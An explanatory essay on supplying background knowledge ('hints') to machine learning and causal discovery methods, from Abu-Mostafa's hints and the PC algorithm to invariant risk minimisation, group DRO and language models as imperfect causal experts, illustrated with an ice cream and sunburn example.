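The assumptions that limit the search can be general ones. We inferred from the resident's social media posts that ice cream and sunburn both cause posting by assuming only that there were no causal loops, no hidden common causes and no effects that exactly cancelled out. Methods based on such assumptions are common enough in the non-experimental sciences that Papineau (2025) proposes a theory of what causation is to explain why they succeed. But general assumptions often leave some arrows undirected, and directing those requires specific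 knowledge about the variables.

Guo and colleagues instead say that researchers used to need solid causal knowledge because they had little data. They suggest that big datasets may help because they measure more of the possible confounders. They are right that more columns may help, but more rows would not, as the diary shows.

### Learning from hints

The term "hint" comes from Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an electrical engineer and computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who introduced the idea in *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990). Abu-Mostafa (1995) compares hints to the game of 20 questions, where a few simple answers greatly narrow the search. A program that learns to recognise trees from photographs, for example, starts without the information that a tree is still a tree when it moves to the left of the picture.

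The formal definition is simple. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, calls the function that a model is trying to learn f, and defines a hint as a set of functions that includes f. Anyone with a test that f passes can apply it to other functions and discard those that fail. The paper describes several types of hint:

- An invariance hint requires the same output for certain pairs of inputs, such as a picture and a shifted copy of it.
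- A monotonicity hint requires the output never to fall as some input rises. If a bank's model approves one applicant, it must also approve someone identical with a higher salary.
- An approximation hint requires the output for a given input to lie within a certain range.

To train a model on a hint, the developer turns it into examples and measures how far the model's outputs violate each one. If E₀ is the average error on the ordinary data and E₁, E₂ and so on are the average violations of the hints, training minimises

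α₀E₀ + α₁E₁ + α₂E₂ + …

where the weights α set the importance of each term. The examples can be imaginary. A bank can invent two applicants who differ only in salary, because the hint requires consistency between the two decisions and doesn't depend on whether either applicant would repay.

Suppose the developer who fitted sunburn = b × ice cream adds the invariance hint that changing the ice cream entry should not change the prediction. An example of the hint is a pair of days with different amounts of ice cream, and the violation is the squared difference between the two predictions. For pairs drawn at random this averages 2b², so with a weight of 1 on the ordinary error and α on the hint, training minimises

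1 − 0.96b + b² + 2αb²

The best slope is 0.48 / (1 + 2α). It falls from 0.48 without the hint to 0.16 when α is 1 and 0.02 when α is 10. A hint applied this way shrinks the spurious slope toward zero as α grows, but no finite α removes it completely.

In this one-input model, the hint has the same form as regularisation, which shrinks a model's weights to stop it from memorising noise. The two differ once the model has a temperature column, because ordinary regularisation would shrink temperature's coefficient as well. More generally, Abu-Mostafa explains in *How Hints Affect Learning* that regularisation may exclude the correct function because it isn't based on a known fact about that function, whereas a true hint cannot exclude it.

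However, whether a hint is true depends on which function the user wants. The pharmacist wants the function that gives 16.4% on ice cream days and 5.6% on other days, so the hint that ice cream makes no difference is false for that function. The mayor wants the function that gives 11% whether people must eat ice cream or can't, and the hint is true for that one. In the continuous version, fully enforcing the hint raises the error on ordinary days from 0.77 to 1.00, so a developer who judged the hint by test accuracy would reject it.

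### A test in currency markets

Abu-Mostafa's own evidence comes from forecasting, where accuracy is the right standard. In *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (1994), Abu-Mostafa trained neural networks to trade the US dollar against four other currencies. The hint was a symmetry. If a pattern in the dollar's price against the German mark implies the dollar will rise, the same pattern in the mark's price against the dollar implies the mark will rise.

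Each network learned from 500 days of prices and traded on the next 253. The average annual return after trading costs was about 5% without the hint and 10% with it. Any restriction on a network can improve its results by reducing overfitting, so Abu-Mostafa also tried a hint made of random targets. It gave about the same return as no hint. A false hint, the opposite of the symmetry, did worse than no hint.

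The comparison with the random hint is the most convincing part because it shows that the content of the symmetry hint mattered. The size of the gain is less certain, since the trading period covered only 32 months and Abu-Mostafa chaired a company called NeuroDollars.

### A search algorithm that accepts hints

Hints fit most naturally into methods that search for a causal graph, such as the PC algorithm, which Sgouritsa and colleagues had language models follow. It can use hints as forbidden arrows, required arrows or an order in time. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm's phases. They are easy to follow in the version of the example that separates sunshine from temperature, where sunshine warms the air and burns people, and heat makes them buy ice cream. The algorithm receives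 only the four columns of data.

1. It starts with all six possible links.
2. It removes links in rounds, with no variable held fixed in the first, one in the second and two in the third. All four variables correlate, so every link survives the first round. With temperature fixed, ice cream is independent of both sunshine and sunburn. With sunshine fixed, temperature is independent of sunburn. Three links are left: ice cream – temperature – sunshine – sunburn.
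3. It looks for colliders among trios in which the two outer variables have no link. Holding temperature fixed made ice cream and sunshine independent, so temperature can't be their common effect. Sunshine can't be a common effect of temperature and sunburn for the same reason.
4. It looks for further directions that follow from the arrows, but there are no arrows yet.

Four causal graphs fit this result, one starting from each variable. If someone forbids an arrow from temperature to sunshine, the link between them must run from sunshine to temperature. The link between temperature and ice cream must then run towards ice cream, since otherwise temperature would be a collider, which step 3 ruled out. Forbidding one arrow therefore sets the direction of two links, including one to ice cream, which wasn't part of the restriction. The link between sunshine and sunburn stays undirected until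 someone adds that sunburn doesn't affect sunshine.

*Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 1995) gives four rules for drawing such conclusions. In the table, "linked" means the direction may still be unknown.

| What is known | What follows | Why the reverse is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| A → B; B and C linked; A and C not linked | B → C | B would be a new collider |
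| A → B → C; A and C linked | A → C | The arrows would form a loop |
| B → D and C → D; A linked to B, C and D; B and C not linked | A → D | Avoiding loops would make A a new collider |
| D → C → B; A linked to B, C and D; B and D not linked | A → B | Avoiding loops would make A a new collider |

Meek proved that these rules find every arrow direction that the data and the hints determine. The first three are enough without hints, and all four are enough with any consistent set of forbidden and required arrows. If a link is still undirected at the end, both directions occur among the graphs that fit the data and the hints. If a required arrow contradicts an established one, the procedure stops and reports failure.

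### Time order

The easiest hints to collect are about time. An analyst sorts the variables into tiers, such as early life, childhood and adolescence. Because later events can't cause earlier ones, the algorithm forbids every arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. Within a tier, arrows may point either way.

*Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) shows that an algorithm that has already drawn every conclusion it can from the data needs only the top rule in the table to work out what the tiers add. The other rules mainly prevent loops, and the time order already does that. In the paper's example, with seven variables and seven links, the data alone determine the direction of two links. Adding three tiers raises this to six.

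Time order can also prevent mistakes in the data analysis if the algorithm uses it from the start. When Bang and colleagues' version tests whether two variables are linked, it never holds a later variable fixed. In the diary, posting comes after both ice cream and sunburn, so the algorithm would skip any test that holds posting fixed. Such a test can't help show that ice cream and sunburn are unrelated, and with limited data it can give a wrong answer that affects later steps.

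Hints therefore sometimes leave more graphs than a search without them. Bang and colleagues give an example with four variables in which ten graphs fit the truth. Without the time order, a single mistaken test deletes a real link and narrows the search to three graphs, all of them wrong. With the time order, the algorithm never runs that test, so it keeps the link and ends with six graphs. Judging a hint only by how far it narrows the answer can therefore be misleading.

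In simulations with known graphs, the version with tiers recovered more of the true links, with little or no increase in false ones. It was also better at finding which variables affect which. Imposing the same order only at the end of the search helped much less.

Bang and colleagues also analysed data on German children from a European health study that followed them from early life to adolescence. Without hints, the algorithm drew 48 arrows, and a third of them (16) pointed backwards in time, which shows how unreliable the directions can be. When the researchers told it which of three waves of the study each variable came from, only three arrows contradicted a finer order based on expert knowledge. This lower count doesn't show that the other arrows are right, because the hints forbid the kind of error being counted.

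A true hint can also make a wrong conclusion seem more certain. Suppose the algorithm receives only the ice cream and sunburn columns, and is told that people eat the ice cream before the burn appears. It keeps a link between the two variables because they correlate, and the time order turns that link into an arrow from ice cream to sunburn. The error comes from the algorithm's assumption that the data include every common cause, when temperature is missing. Bang and colleagues state this assumption and plan to relax it.

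### Hints when there is no graph to search

A network that classifies photographs has thousands of pixels as inputs and no list of variables that an analyst could put in order. Developers therefore give hints as labels on the training data, together with a training objective that uses them. The approaches differ greatly in how much work they demand. Waterbirds, with its 4,795 training images, gives an idea of the cost:

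| Hint | What a person supplies | Amount for Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Environment labels | Where or when each batch of data originated | One per batch, but the images would have to come from several sources |
| Group labels for all the training data | The background of every image | 4,795 labels |
| Group labels for retraining the last layer | The background of a small, balanced set | 224 images, if each combination matches the rarest one |
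| Marks on inputs | An outline of what may matter in each image | 4,795 outlines |

### Environment labels

Arjovsky and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses labels that divide the training data into environments, such as towns or hospitals. The network has two parts: Φ, which extracts features from the input, and w, which turns the features into a prediction. Training minimises the total error over the environments,

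R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …

on condition that the same w is the best possible one for those features in every environment. A feature whose relationship with the outcome changes from place to place fails this condition. In practice, developers replace the condition with a penalty, because enforcing it exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another.

The idea relies on causal relationships being stable. In a model with few inputs, they can still vary from place to place. In a town where everyone wears sunscreen, fewer people burn on hot days, even though the sun works the same way. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Causality for Machine Learning* (2020) calls causal relationships invariant by definition, which is too strong for such a model.

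We can apply the condition to the two towns with different climates. If the data include temperature, a model that predicts a 20% chance of sunburn on hot days and 2% on cold days is the best possible in both towns, so it passes. If the data include only ice cream, the right prediction for an ice cream day is 16.4% in one town and 7.5% in the other, so a model that uses ice cream fails. A model that ignores ice cream also fails, because the overall sunburn rate is 11% in one town and 3.8% in the other. We can therefore detect the problem from the labels, but no model restricted to the ice cream column can solve it.

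Labels that mark a different kind of change can solve this problem. Suppose half the data come from the original diary and half from a period with the same weather when a lottery decided who ate ice cream. A model trained in the ordinary way on the mixture predicts 13.7% with ice cream and 8.3% without. Predicting 11% every day, which is the mayor's answer, is the only prediction that is the best possible in both periods. The labels take almost no work, since someone only has to note when the lottery began, but the town had to hold the lottery.

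The standard test of the method is Coloured MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits that a model must sort into low and high. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases. A model that relied on colour alone would therefore score 85% in training and 10% in the test, while one that relied on shape alone could score at most 75% in both.

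Later tests of invariant risk minimisation were discouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried it on another set of coloured digits, dividing the data into environments in two ways, and it never did better than ordinary training. Converting the images to grey worked perfectly. Each label in that dataset had its own pair of colours. If the pairs didn't overlap, colour revealed the label in every environment, so no division of the data could have shown that colour was unreliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the penalty version also failed on variations of Coloured MNIST itself, most clearly when colour was the reliable feature and shape was not.

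A developer who knows that colour is irrelevant can remove it, as in the grey images. Environment labels are for cases where nobody knows which feature is spurious, but then it is also hard to check whether the environments differ in the right way.

### Group labels

Group labels require someone to name the suspect feature. The developer divides the training data by every combination of that feature and the correct answer, such as waterbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, then minimises the error on whichever group is doing worst:

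min over θ of max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

This method raised accuracy on the worst combination in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds test from 6.7% with ordinary training to 86%. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call the need for group labels during training a strong assumption. Part of the later research they survey tries to reduce this need, for instance by labelling a small sample and using a model to predict the rest.

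Group DRO, applied to the two-column diary, produces a model that predicts a 50% risk of sunburn every day. The groups are ice cream days with and without sunburn, and other days with and without it. If the model predicts a sunburn risk of q on ice cream days, its squared error is (1 − q)² on those with sunburn and q² on those without. The larger of these two errors is smallest when q is 0.5, and the same holds for the other days.

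That removes the reliance on ice cream, but the true rate is 11%. The Waterbirds dataset doesn't have this problem because a clear picture leaves little doubt about the type of bird, so a model can do well on every group. Group DRO suits such tasks much better than forecasts of uncertain events.

An alternative that requires less labeling is to train the network normally, then refit only its last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size. The earlier layers may have learned to detect both birds and backgrounds, and the last layer determines how much weight each gets. In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so using it doesn't help the refitted layer classify the images. The rarest combination in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced set drawn from it would contain 224. Finding those 56 requires checking the backgrounds of many more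 waterbirds, so the labeling work is somewhat greater than 224 images.

The rarest of the diary's four groups is the 28 days with sunburn and no ice cream, so a balanced set has 28 days from each group, or 112 in total. Half of these are sunburn days, so a model refitted on them would again predict a 50% risk of sunburn.

Both methods protect only against features that somebody labelled. The mix of examples within a labelled group can also change, as it did when researchers altered the species in the rare Waterbirds group.

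### Marks on the inputs

Another approach is to mark the inputs that should not affect the answer and penalise the network for responding to them. Researchers call this training a model to be "right for the right reasons". If m is 1 for a marked input and 0 for any other, training minimises

average loss + λ × average of [m₁ × (slope for input 1)² + m₂ × (slope for input 2)² + …]

where each slope measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. For a straight-line model this is Abu-Mostafa's invariance hint again, and the ice cream coefficient in the one-input model becomes 0.48 / (1 + λ).

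The hint is more useful when the model has a better input to fall back on. With a thermometer of reliability 0.8, ordinary training leaves a spurious coefficient of 0.20 on ice cream. Marking ice cream as irrelevant, with a very large λ, removes it:

| Model using the noisy thermometer | Error on ordinary days | Error on lottery days |
|---|---|---|
| With ice cream as well | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| With ice cream marked as irrelevant | 0.71 | 0.71 |

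The hint makes predictions worse by 0.02 in ordinary conditions but improves them by 0.06 when the link between weather and ice cream breaks. A mayor would gladly accept that trade-off, but a pharmacist would not if they expected no lotteries or price cuts to break that link.

One mark covers all 1,000 days of the diary, because ice cream is always in the same column. Photographs take far more work to mark, since the bird is in a different place in each one. The penalty applies only to inputs that someone has marked. If the data include an unmarked column for iced drinks, the network can use that instead of ice cream and keep much of the spurious correlation. Because the penalty limits only the response to small changes, a complicated network can satisfy it on the training examples and still respond to a large change in a marked input.

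### More computing power instead of hints

Many AI researchers distrust built-in human knowledge. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built around human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If that pattern holds here, a larger network trained on more data will outperform a model that relies on hints that took months to write.

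For hints that only save time, the objection is persuasive. A computer 120,000 times faster could check every graph for ten variables about as quickly as today's could check only those that fit a known full order of the variables. Abu-Mostafa also expected hints to matter less when the training data are more informative, and each new hint to add less once a few are in use. He recommended them for problems that people don't understand well enough to program directly but know something about beyond the examples.

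A program that knows the rules of chess or Go can play millions of games against itself and see what follows from each move. Every game is an experiment, so more computing power allows more experiments. But a model trained on the diary can't try anything, so more computing power doesn't help it distinguish the weather world from the additive world.

General methods also contain more human knowledge than the objection suggests. Developers routinely train image models on randomly cropped copies of each picture. A comment on Hobbhahn and Seiler's *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment* describes this as relying on a symmetry, because a small shift hardly changes what a picture shows. This is one of Abu-Mostafa's invariance hints, with the cropped copies serving as the invented examples. Language models also take in human causal knowledge from the explanations in their training text.

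Hobbhahn and Seiler expect powerful AI systems to learn their causal models mainly from data, perhaps with some human input. They worry that people see causes too readily and that researchers could build the same habit into their models. That worry is a stronger argument against hints than the history of chess programs, because data can't correct a mistaken hint about a question the data can't settle. If someone gave a search algorithm the hint that eating ice cream heats the town, the resulting graph would fit the diary perfectly, and it would imply that banning ice cream would cut the sunburn rate from 11% to 5.6%.

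## Choosing where hints come from and catching wrong ones

How often a false hint gets into a search depends on where the hints come from. The main sources are time stamps, earlier experiments, domain experts, crowds and language models.

### The cost in questions

The obvious way to collect hints is to ask how each pair of variables is related. Ten variables make 45 pairs, and 1,000 variables make 499,500. At ten seconds per pair, the larger set would take one expert about 35 forty-hour weeks.

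Asking for an order takes fewer questions than asking about direct effects, because some answers follow from others. If A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C, so nobody has to ask about that pair. Direct effects can't be inferred this way, since A may or may not affect C directly even when A affects B and B affects C. A person can build an order by inserting one variable at a time into a sorted list, comparing it with the middle item first and halving the remaining range with each question.

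| Question | 10 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| When did each variable take its value? | 10 | 1,000 |
| Which variables have no causes here, and what does each variable directly affect? | 11 | 1,001 |
| Which of these two comes first? | at most 25 | at most 8,977 |
| How is this pair related? | 45 | 499,500 |
| How are these three related? | 120 | about 166 million |

Sorting saves questions only if the person can put any two variables in order. Neither ice cream nor sunburn affects the other, so the correct answer for that pair is "neither", which doesn't show which half of the list to search next. A single wrong answer can also put a variable on the wrong side of many others.

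*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) points out a different weakness in the second row's method, which commits to each answer before asking the next question. One of the methods that *CauTion* (2026) reviews saves questions in another way, by asking only about links whose direction the data don't determine.

Language models make it practical to ask long lists of questions, but answering them still takes computation. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* tested every pair of variables in both directions, which took about 2.5 million queries for six networks.

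### Time stamps, experiments and people

Time stamps are the easiest source of hints to get and among the most reliable. They rule out arrows from later events to earlier ones, but they never show that an arrow exists. The recorded time can also differ from the time of the event, as when a clinic logs a Saturday burn on Monday. The diary has only one line per day, so we can't use its dates to put temperature, ice cream and sunburn in order.

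Earlier experiments are the only source of hints based directly on interventions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream* describes a research group that uses large genetic datasets in which some causes are already known to predict what removing particular genes would do. But each experiment tests only a narrow question. If the town had held its ice cream lottery years ago, the result would rule out the graph in which ice cream heats the town. It would not rule out the graph in which sunburn heats the town and the heat increases ice cream sales, because the lottery would not have changed who got burned.

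Domain experts know about mechanisms that no one has tested in the dataset, but they often disagree. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of Alzheimer's disease that five experts helped to draw. The graph includes an arrow if at least two experts agreed on it, and their individual graphs differed substantially. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared graphs that two clinicians drew from the same mental health sessions. The clinicians' graphs scored 0.37 to 0.53 for similarity to each other, and a language model's graphs scored 0.38 to 0.46 against the clinicians'. The model's graphs therefore differed from the clinicians' about as much as the clinicians' differed from each other, but this doesn't show that any of the graphs was right.

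Crowds can divide the work. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, cite a network of 394 variables that researchers built from the judgements of about 100 people. Asking about each of its 77,421 pairs of variables once would take about 774 questions per person. In their own study, 20 people rated possible effects in Asia, a standard eight-variable test network about lung disease. Some participants were confident about nearly everything, while others' confidence varied widely from question to question. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating each person's accuracy and weighting their answers accordingly. In *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*, Bagrow (2018) paid online workers to propose causal links and to check individual ones.

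Taking a majority vote helps when people make unrelated mistakes. If 15 people each independently have a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 95% of the time. If they share a misconception, adding more people only makes the wrong answer look better supported. *Belief Miner* (2024) uses crowds to find such shared illusions, and *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) says it is often unrealistic to assume that errors are independent.

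### Two wrong hints

In the three-variable example, temperature stands for the weather as a whole, so someone who tells a search algorithm that temperature doesn't affect sunburn is giving it a false hint. This is an easy mistake, because ultraviolet light burns skin and heat doesn't.

Suppose the algorithm is also given the hint that nothing affects temperature. The best remaining explanation for why people burn more on days with more ice cream is that ice cream causes sunburn. In the continuous version of the example, the resulting graph is temperature → ice cream → sunburn, and the estimated effect of ice cream on sunburn is 0.48 instead of zero.

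The records can expose this mistake. If temperature were linked to sunburn only through ice cream, the two would be unrelated among days with the same amount of ice cream. The partial correlation, which is the correlation left after removing what ice cream explains, should then be zero. It is

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.48) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.48²)) = 0.41

With 100 days of records, that is about four standard errors from zero. The diary shows the same conflict. Among ice cream days, the resident burned on 20% of the hot ones and 2% of the cold ones, although the graph implies that the weather should make no difference. An algorithm that treats the hint as final may return its graph without a warning, so the analyst has to run this check separately.

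No such check catches the false hint that ice cream drives temperature. This hint gives the graph ice cream → temperature → sunburn, which implies correlations of 0.8 between ice cream and temperature, 0.6 between temperature and sunburn, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between ice cream and sunburn. All three match the data exactly. The graph also correctly implies that ice cream and sunburn are unrelated once temperature is held fixed. Yet it implies that ice cream has an effect of 0.48 on sunburn, when the true effect is zero.

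Only an intervention can reveal the error. If the town hands out ice cream by lottery, the false graph predicts that ice cream and sunburn will still have a correlation of 0.48, but the correlation will be zero. (Hourly records might show that the town warms up before the kiosk opens, but using them would mean adding another hint, about time.)

### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit discards every graph that contradicts the hint. A soft limit only makes such graphs less likely, so that data can outweigh it. The usual soft method scores each graph by

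log P(data | graph) + log P(graph)

where the second term expresses how plausible the graph was before anyone looked at the data. A hard limit sets that probability to zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that temperature doesn't affect sunburn, and so gives the false graph 99 to 1 odds over the true one. Both graphs have two arrows, so neither is simpler. The squared error in predicting sunburn is 0.77 with the false graph and 0.64 with the true one. A typical day of records therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true graph by √(0.77/0.64), or about 1.1. The odds are even after about 50 days and about 100 to 1 in favour of the true graph after 100 days.

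If the same person is 99% sure that ice cream heats the town, softening the hint doesn't help. Both graphs predict the same records, so each day's data multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them at 99 to 1 even after a million days.

Soft limits can also let flawed data overrule a true hint. With a thermometer of reliability 0.8, adjusting for its readings leaves a spurious coefficient of 0.20 on ice cream. Suppose an algorithm ignores the measurement error and starts with a 99% prior probability that ice cream has no direct effect on sunburn. It would wrongly favor a direct effect after about 580 days of data, even with the usual penalty for adding an arrow. Something similar may have happened in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026). When a standard method used data to prune a language model's graph one arrow at a time, the number of wrong causal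 conclusions rose by 138%. A method that repeatedly resampled possible causes did better than the unpruned graph.

A hard limit is therefore safer when the hint is certain and the measurements are poor. If the hint is doubtful and the data can test it, a soft limit is safer. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) uses soft hints for this reason, and deliberately corrupts some of them to measure how much performance drops. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) also learns from the data how much weight to give its hints. With hints from a language model, its score for ranking true arrows above false ones rose by 0.067 on air quality data and 0.089 on medical data. The gain was 0.002 on traffic data, where the variables had no meaningful names and the hints had to come from statistics instead.

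*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) objects that neither kind of limit helps an analyst much in finding where a hint conflicts with the data. It treats each hint as an assumption that other evidence can overturn, and records which assumptions were overturned. That would make the mistaken hint about temperature and sunburn much easier to find.

A true hint can become false. Andrew Lampinen, whose experiments showed that passively trained models can learn to experiment, warned on the Causal Bandits Podcast in December 2023 that constraining a system's reasoning too strongly makes it more fragile, because it breaks down when the world doesn't match the assumptions. If the kiosk started using an ingredient that sensitises skin, ice cream might have a real effect of 0.2. A model with a hard rule that ice cream is harmless would attribute the extra burns to the weather,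 and its temperature coefficient would rise from 0.6 to 0.76. Its forecasts would remain good on ordinary days, but it would still wrongly predict that the mayor's ban would prevent no burns.

### Language models as imperfect experts

Researchers disagree about whether language models should supply hints. *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts* (Long, Piché et al., 2023) proposes using them while allowing for mistakes. Its method starts with all the graphs that fit the data and asks the language model only about links whose direction the data don't settle. It then calculates the probability that each narrowing of the set would keep the true graph, and stops before the risk of losing it exceeds a chosen limit.

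In the four-variable example, the data leave three links undirected (ice cream – temperature – sunshine – sunburn), and four of the eight possible combinations of directions fit the data. Suppose an expert who is wrong 10% of the time gives the correct direction for each link. Judged separately, the three answers have a 73% chance of all being right. Ruling out the four combinations that contradict the data raises that chance to 81%.

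If the user accepts a 5% risk, the method adopts only the arrow from temperature to ice cream, which is 99% likely to be right, and leaves the other two links undirected. Accepting everything an expert says becomes much riskier as the number of links grows. Ten independent answers, each 90% reliable, have a 35% chance of all being right, and one wrong arrow excludes the true graph.

Simulated experts with fixed error rates behaved as the theory predicts. Two versions of GPT-3.5 also brought the results closer to the true graphs, but one of them was overconfident, so the method underestimated the risk. On Alarm, a network for monitoring hospital patients, the method ruled out the true graph even when the researchers allowed very little risk. Long and colleagues partly blame ambiguous descriptions of the variables.

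Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, argue that experts should supply the causal order of the variables instead of arrows between them. Even a perfect expert who sees only two variables can't tell a direct effect from an indirect one. If asked whether sunshine makes people eat ice cream, the expert would say yes, and the algorithm would add a direct arrow, although sunshine works only through temperature in the four-variable example. Placing sunshine before ice cream is correct whether the effect is direct or indirect. An order is also enough to choose what to adjust for if there are no hidden common causes, because the analyst can hold fixed everything that comes before the supposed cause.

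Real experts contradict themselves when they judge pairs one at a time. On Child, a medical network with 20 variables, GPT-4's answers about pairs formed more than 10,000 loops. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore asked about three variables at a time, told the model to avoid loops, and took a majority vote on each pair. This way, Phi-3, a much smaller model, made 69 errors in the Child graph, while GPT-4 made 148 when judging pairs. The comparison somewhat overstates Phi-3's performance, because GPT-4 settled Phi-3's tied votes and a separate step removed any remaining loops.

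Asking about every group of three also takes more questions than asking about every pair, so this version of the method gives up the efficiency of an order in return for accuracy. The resulting orders usually improved the output of search algorithms. With 250 records of a nerve pain network, one algorithm's order contradicted an average of 10.4 true arrows without hints and 5.0 with them, but on Child, the same algorithm's average rose from 3.0 to 3.5 with hints.

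### The case for keeping them out of the decision

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* rejects both hard and soft hints from language models. It would let researchers use a model to guide where an algorithm searches next, but only the data to determine whether an arrow exists and which way it points.

One of its arguments is that adding a language model's score to a data score mixes quantities on different scales. This is a fair criticism of arbitrary scores but not of genuine probabilities, since Bayes' theorem requires adding their logarithms. In practice, however, a language model's stated confidence is often not a reliable probability, as Long and colleagues found.

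The paper's experiment is more troubling for supporters of soft hints, because the soft scoring method rejected few of the wrong ones. The hints came from GPT-4 and covered 14 standard networks, using either carefully edited background information or general text from sources such as Wikipedia. The method rejected few wrong hints with either source. The edited text led to fewer errors, but only because people had improved it beforehand.

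A drawback of the proposed rule is that an algorithm using only the data must either leave open whether ice cream heats the town or pick a direction arbitrarily. The paper's own search method also starts by removing pairs of variables that a language model rates as very unlikely to be related. Unless a later step restores those pairs, the language model's rating rules out any arrow between them.

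### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some early successes came from memorization. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of the variables in the Asia network, and it reproduced every arrow. A method based on a language model had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, which experts published after the model's training data ended. Using the model's graph to guide the PC algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a small version of GPT-5 also reproduced Asia almost perfectly but reproduced little or nothing of the other networks tested.

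Srivastava and colleagues also tested forbidden arrows. On data about bus delays in Sweden, correct prohibitions from experts raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.70. On two medical graphs, they forbade a random selection of the arrows that the language model had not proposed, and F1 fell. The absence of an arrow from a language model's proposals is therefore poor evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, Mohsin, Ather and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 choose directions for links whose direction the data left open, and compared its choices with coin flips on the same links. Claude's choices scored 0.083 higher on F1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.146). Coin flips also scored higher than leaving the links undirected, so studies that omit this comparison exaggerate how much a language model knows.

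Guaranteeing the quality of such hints is harder. The method that Mohsin and colleagues tested needs many separate networks with known answers. They had eight, but with ten confidence thresholds to choose from, they would have needed 265 to guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted hints are wrong on average, even if the model made no mistakes on any of the networks. That guarantee still wouldn't ensure that the true graph is kept, because one wrong hint in ten is enough to exclude it.

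They also tried keeping every graph that contradicted no more than a set number of hints. This tolerates some errors from the language model, but it works only if the true graph is among the candidates that the data analysis produces. That happened in only 3 of 80 planned tasks, so better hints alone could not have solved the problem in those tests.

*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The method builds one graph from data and another from GPT-4o's answers, then keeps the arrows that appear in both. It resolves most differences with a score that gives 65% of the weight to two statistical measures and 35% to the language model.

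| Dataset | F1, data alone | F1, GPT-4o with variable descriptions | F1, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Walking | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Coma | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Food processing | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o did worst on the walking data, where its hints gave a worse result than using data alone. Removing the descriptions lowered the combined score on the Alzheimer's data from 0.88 to 0.65. When the statistical measures can't separate two directions, the language model's share of the score determines which one is chosen, so this method could still produce the result that ice cream heats the town.

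These results support using language models to propose hints, but not treating their answers as fact. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, reaches a similar position, noting that manual annotation doesn't scale and recommending soft limits with a record of where each hint came from.

### Dividing the work between models and people

Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research, whose team reported GPT-4's early successes on causal tasks, favours combining language models with human oversight. In *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says this has halved the time it takes to design high-quality analyses, because the model handles "the tedious, obvious parts". The article doesn't explain how this was measured. It also reports that language models made correct causal arguments about 97% of the time on basic tasks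 and 86% on harder ones. Kıcıman advises caution with decisions that affect people's health.

A model that is 86% accurate would make about six mistakes when answering 45 questions about ten variables. People would then have to find those mistakes, and reviewing all 45 answers would take up much of the time saved by using the model.

It takes less work to reverse each hint in turn and run the search again. If the fit gets worse, the hint can be checked against the data using the partial correlation. If the fit stays the same but the answer to the user's question changes, checking the hint requires an expert or an experiment. In the three-variable example, reversing the arrow from temperature to sunburn changes neither the fit nor the mayor's answer, so that arrow doesn't need checking. Reversing the arrow from temperature to ice cream also leaves the fit unchanged, but it moves the estimated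 effect of ice cream on sunburn from 0 to 0.48. Thirty days of the lottery would be enough to check that arrow, because the correlation between ice cream and temperature would be either about 0.8 or about zero.
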